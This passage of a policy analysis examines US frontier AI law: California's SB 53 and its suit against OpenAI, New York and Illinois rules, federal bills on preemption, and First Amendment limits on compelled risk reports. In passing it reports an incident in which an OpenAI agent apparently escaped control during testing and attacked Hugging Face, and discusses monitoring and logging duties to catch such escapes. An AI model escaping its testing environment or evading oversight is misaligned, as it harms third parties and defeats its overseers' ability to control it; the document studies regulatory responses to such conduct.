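The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisance, but not SB 53. Vinyas doesn't list any claim under SB 53 either. This is slightly surprising, because the state could have sued for SB 53's own penalties or treated a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

Several of the allegations also resemble breaches of SB 53. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI did not implement the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could argue that SB 53 binds it only to its Frontier Governance Framework, not to the older Preparedness Framework. That argument would not apply under the Unfair Competition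 Law, which covers misleading promises in any document.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up its profits. He may also be holding back an SB 53 claim because, he says, OpenAI has not handed over the information he would need to prove some breaches. The state could ask to add that claim later.

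When California faced the kind of accident that had motivated SB 53, its attorney general seems to have relied on laws that predate frontier AI. He also had to request a list of incidents by subpoena, because SB 53 does not require developers to report most losses of control. This does not show that OpenAI complied with the Act or that the Act is useless.

### How much the three duties helped

Logs helped most, although no AI law required OpenAI to keep them. The AI Act's logging rules, once they apply, will not cover this kind of testing unless it takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI could have recorded less without breaking any logging rule, which would have limited what METR could discover. Tamper-evident storage would have made the records more trustworthy, but it would not have led anyone to read them sooner.

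The risk-reporting duties had a smaller effect. No transparency report was due because OpenAI had not released the models, but Bonta could compare the company's conduct with specific promises in its published policies. The confidential summaries of internal use should in principle have covered dangers like this one, at least if testing counts as internal use. If OpenAI files them at the end of each calendar quarter, the first one after the attack was due on 30 September, the day Bonta served his subpoena. But OpenAI sends that summary to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 does not clearly allow the office to pass it to Bonta.

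Whistleblower protection seems to have contributed little before the attack. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, but there is no public sign that they also went to the state. If OpenAI's legal framework promised the monitoring they found lacking, they could have safely reported a breach of SB 53, even if they were not covered employees.

### What stricter rules would have changed

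The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined reportable incidents more broadly than California's law does. It covered a frontier model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, and a critical failure of a developer's controls. The developer would have had to report either within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions far better than it fits California's list, and neither description depends on deception. New York replaced that definition in March 2026, four months before the attack.

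A broader definition would produce more reports, some of them about trivial events. An office with a few technical specialists could handle even 80 reports from one company in a few months, and could look for patterns across companies. The harder problem is that a reporting deadline runs from discovery. OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it, so even a one-hour deadline would have started only after the damage was done. A company that monitors its agents badly also discovers, and therefore reports, fewer incidents.

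For that reason, a stricter reporting rule would need to include a duty to monitor. Legislators could require developers to log what their agents do in tests, check those logs continuously, and keep a copy of the network records where the agents cannot reach it. Such monitoring might have revealed the escape in the weeks before the attack, when the state says there were already signs of it. The duty would also move the law closer to a safety standard, because someone would have to decide how much monitoring is enough.

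Some of this could still come from Congress or the courts. Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would make companies report attempts by AI to evade human oversight, even if no harm followed. Vinyas notes that other states suing OpenAI have asked judges for remedies ranging from mandatory incident disclosure to a halt on new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. California's own request is vaguer. If Bonta wins, the judge will have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring of an AI agent, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

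## Federal preemption and free-speech challenges

Congress could replace the state frontier AI laws, or courts could strike down the parts that require developers to publish statements about risk. Neither has happened yet, but members of Congress have drafted several replacements, and in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law on climate-risk reports that resembles SB 53 in some respects.

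### The December 2025 executive order

*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. If it doesn't, a court may still find preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the federal one, or when federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state rules. Each kind of preemption depends on an existing federal law, and Congress has not passed one on catastrophic risk from AI.

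President Trump tried to restrain the states through an executive order on 11 December 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, including any that might force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. He threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and asked for a bill that would create a national standard.

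By May 2026, xAI and the Justice Department were both challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). That law concerns discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. The department does not appear to have sued over the laws of California, New York or Illinois. New York and Illinois enacted theirs after Trump signed the order.

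A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge. It could argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce, but that argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The voluntary commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 do not displace state law either.

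### What Congress has proposed

| Proposal | Duties on developers | Audits or power to block a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks; whistleblower protection | Audits twice a year | Displaces laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Published frameworks; incident reports | Licensed outside verifiers for the very largest developers | State attorneys general can opt in to receive incident reports |
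| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | A duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Government could block a release | Overrides state AI laws |

Accounts of the three proposals do not mention a duty to keep audit logs. The separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect workers but not require risk reports.

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June. Its frameworks closely resemble California's, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer that broke the rules for 30 days could owe $30 million, whereas California could fine it $1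 million if a court treated the same conduct as one violation. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face audits twice a year.

The draft would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but not laws on its use or deployment. The state frontier laws cover both. Their frameworks govern tests during development, while their transparency reports are due on release. According to a document from Trahan's office, the three states' laws would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft itself does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

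Laws that apply to every kind of business should mostly survive federal preemption because they do not specifically regulate AI development. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, relies on unfair competition and nuisance law.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in all. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a licensing system for auditors as the bill's most distinctive provision. An under secretary at the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and the very largest developers would have to hire them to continuously assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. In Illinois, by contrast, no official approves auditors. Developers under the federal bill would still choose and pay their verifiers, so auditors would still face commercial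 pressure, but a verifier that was too lenient might lose its licence.

The same official could set minimum requirements for frameworks. This would address a major weakness of the state laws, which let a company comply by following a vague framework it wrote itself. The official could also adjust the computing threshold of 10^26 operations as the technology changes. Restrepo considers preemption the question that has stalled federal AI policy for years, and the sponsors' June draft suggests their position on it.

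In September, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (the senior Democrat in the talks) were negotiating a bill that would go beyond procedural duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on aides and other people close to the negotiations. The bill would place a *duty of care* on developers, requiring them to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

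This would come close to the approval system that the state laws avoid. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test models. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz said only that his committee might consider a bill that month.

None of these proposals appears to have passed either chamber. They compete with dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Any bill not enacted by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with different leaders, because Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could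 bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

### State clauses that accept federal compliance

The states have also planned for a federal law that does not displace theirs. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the federal rules does not have to send California a second report.

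Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without preemption, and California designated the Act's incident-reporting rules as a substitute for its own. A developer that lost control of a model could then report to the Commerce Department alone. If it missed the federal deadline, it would also violate California law, and the state attorney general could sue. California could withdraw the designation if the federal rules became weaker. With preemption, Congress would decide whether the federal rules replaced the state's.

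California's clause covers only incident reports, so a developer relying on it would still owe the state its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. New York took a similar approach when it adopted much of California's text. Illinois adds an audit condition, so a federal law that doesn't require an outside audit would probably not excuse a developer from Illinois's requirements. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers might satisfy that condition for the largest developers, but perhaps not for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

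### How courts treat compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it, and this protection extends to companies. Courts are more tolerant of disclosure rules for *commercial speech*, such as advertisements and product labels. Judges apply one of three tests, which differ in how hard they make a rule to defend.

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
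|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, without undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other rules on commercial speech | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances without going much further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |

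The first test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer in Ohio. His advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they would still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs. Justice Clarence Thomas has since written that the Court should reconsider the case, according to a commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank.

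State laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, so a law that a court would easily uphold as a consumer warning requirement can fail if the court decides that it makes a company express an opinion.

### Social media rules and climate reports

In 2022, California enacted AB 587, which required large social media platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other kinds of content. X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, challenged the law in court.

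The trial judge applied the lenient *Zauderer* test, reasoning that the law only required platforms to describe their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). It held that the reports on categories of content were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. The court reasoned that writing a belief into a company policy does not turn it into commercial speech (quoted on Eric Goldman's blog in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). The ruling left in place the duty to publish terms of service, because X had not appealed that part.

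A frontier AI framework is also a company policy on a contested subject. But some parts of it are much closer to a description of a security practice, such as a rule for storing model weights, than to a view on a political question, such as a platform's definition of racism.

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided an even closer case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, in which business groups challenged two California climate laws. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, also wrote the emissions law.

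The court divided the required disclosures into three groups:

- Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys are facts that matter to investors. The court treated them as commercial speech, and the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny.
- Emissions from suppliers, customers and other outsiders are too remote from the company's own business. The court applied strict scrutiny, and the requirement probably fails.
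- Climate-risk reports involve judgements about an uncertain future. The court applied strict scrutiny here too, and the whole law probably fails.

The judges compared the first group to product warnings but described the risk reports as "subjective ideological assessments", a phrase quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the reports would have required companies to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should influence their strategy.

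In this preliminary ruling, the Ninth Circuit decided only whether to block the laws while the case continues. One of the three judges partly dissented, and either side could seek a rehearing. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there may find them persuasive.

### xAI's suit over training data

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on free-speech grounds. The closest AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

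xAI argues that the law compels it to speak and discriminates against its viewpoint, destroys the value of its trade secrets, and is unconstitutionally vague. The trial court applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026, nine days after the climate ruling, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the trial court's decision. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November.

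The appeal could affect more than training-data rules, depending on which legal test the judges choose. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California and its supporters want a more lenient test than the trial court used. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*) that the court's reasoning would influence every later AI regulation. He expects California to win, but a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the public reporting requirements in all three state frontier laws.

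The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53's transparency reports than against AB 2013. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the argument depends partly on whether a company could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. AB 2013 also covers models released before the legislature passed it, which helps xAI's case. SB 53's reports cover new releases, and developers may redact trade secrets from them.

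### Whether a risk report is a fact or an opinion

California has a good argument that a transparency report is a factual disclosure about a product. If a model completed 20 of 100 hacking tasks, the company can report that number without endorsing any view of AI. Customers who plan to connect the model to their own systems have an obvious reason to want that number. The developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, so the state does not dictate a conclusion. A company that thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated can say so in the same document, provided it does not mislead.

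A developer would reply that SB 53 requires more than test scores. The developer must summarise its assessment of *catastrophic risk*, a category the legislature defined, and estimate whether its model could contribute to an event that has never happened. Experts disagree about how likely such events are and what companies should do about them, so these estimates resemble the predictions in the climate-risk reports. Parts of the framework also cover models that a company uses only internally, and those parts have no obvious connection to a commercial transaction.

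The required disclosures include both facts, such as a release date, a test result or the name of an outside evaluator, and judgements, such as a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. After *Sanchez*, a court in California could well uphold the requirement to publish facts and apply strict scrutiny to the requirement to publish judgements. If it struck down the latter, it would have to decide whether the rest of the law could stand.

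Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a better case than it had in the climate case. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors, and a developer knows things about its model that nobody else can easily find out. But the state would have to explain why milder measures would not work. In the climate case, the court suggested encouraging voluntary disclosure, but California can answer that its legislature found voluntary AI reports inconsistent and often thin. The court also suggested regulating emissions directly. By similar reasoning, a state that could not require an AI company to discuss its risks might, oddly, have to set safety standards instead, which would burden the company much more.

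The lack of evidence that risk reports make AI safer could also hurt California in court. WilmerHale notes that the court credited studies showing that mandatory reporting cut companies' own emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable figures for AI risk reports, since SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

### Why logs and confidential filings are safer

A duty to keep logs is less exposed to free-speech challenges because it requires a company to record events rather than publish its opinion of them. American brokers have kept records under SEC rules for decades. A state could require developers to log what their agents do and show the logs to an investigator on request, without asking for an opinion about catastrophic risk. Whistleblower protections are even less exposed because they mainly forbid retaliation, and the workplace notices they require briefly state the law.

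Confidential reports to an agency fall in between. The internal-use summaries under the state frontier laws contain the same kind of judgement as a public risk report, but the company does not have to present that judgement to customers or the press. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the drug industry's challenge to an Oregon law that requires manufacturers to report price information to a state agency. Confidentiality also weakens a trade-secret claim, since competitors never see the document.

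Sending a report to an official does not entirely remove the free-speech problem. Platforms had to submit their AB 587 reports to the attorney general, and the court still applied strict scrutiny, although the state was going to publish those reports. A developer could also argue that California has less need to require public summaries if it can learn about a danger from confidential ones. The state would answer that an agency with few specialists benefits when journalists and academics can check the company's claims.

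Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring companies to publish test results, methods and the safeguards in place, and to send their predictions to the state in confidence. The public would then not see the company's explanation of why it considers a model safe, which is often the most revealing part of a report.

### One national rule or several state rules

The best argument for a national rule is that the danger crosses state lines. A model that California and New York regulate could help someone make a pathogen in Ohio, which has no frontier AI law. The federal government also has classified knowledge of weapons and more money than the states to hire people who can evaluate models. It could send every company's incident reports to one office, which would make patterns easier to see. Developers would also have one reporting deadline instead of several.

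The burden of complying with different state laws is easy to exaggerate because the three frontier AI laws are similar. That burden would grow if twenty more states passed laws with different definitions, which is a reasonable fear but has not happened.

The best argument for state rules is that three states have each enacted at least one of the three duties for frontier developers, while Congress has debated AI for years without enacting any. States can also learn from one another whether Illinois's annual audits work and whether New York's three-day deadline is practical. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. If a new danger appeared during the three-year freeze, states could not pass a new rule on AI development, and Congress might not act quickly either.

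A federal law could keep most of the benefits of both federal and state regulation by setting a national minimum and letting states go further. If Congress insists on displacing state law, the safest way would be to displace one duty at a time, and only once an equivalent federal duty has taken effect and an agency has the staff to enforce it. This would give companies less certainty than a single national code, but each state rule would stay in force until a federal one was ready to replace it.

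The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so it would also apply to a national law. If the courts decide that a published risk assessment is a forced opinion, the frameworks in the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would face the same challenge as California's.
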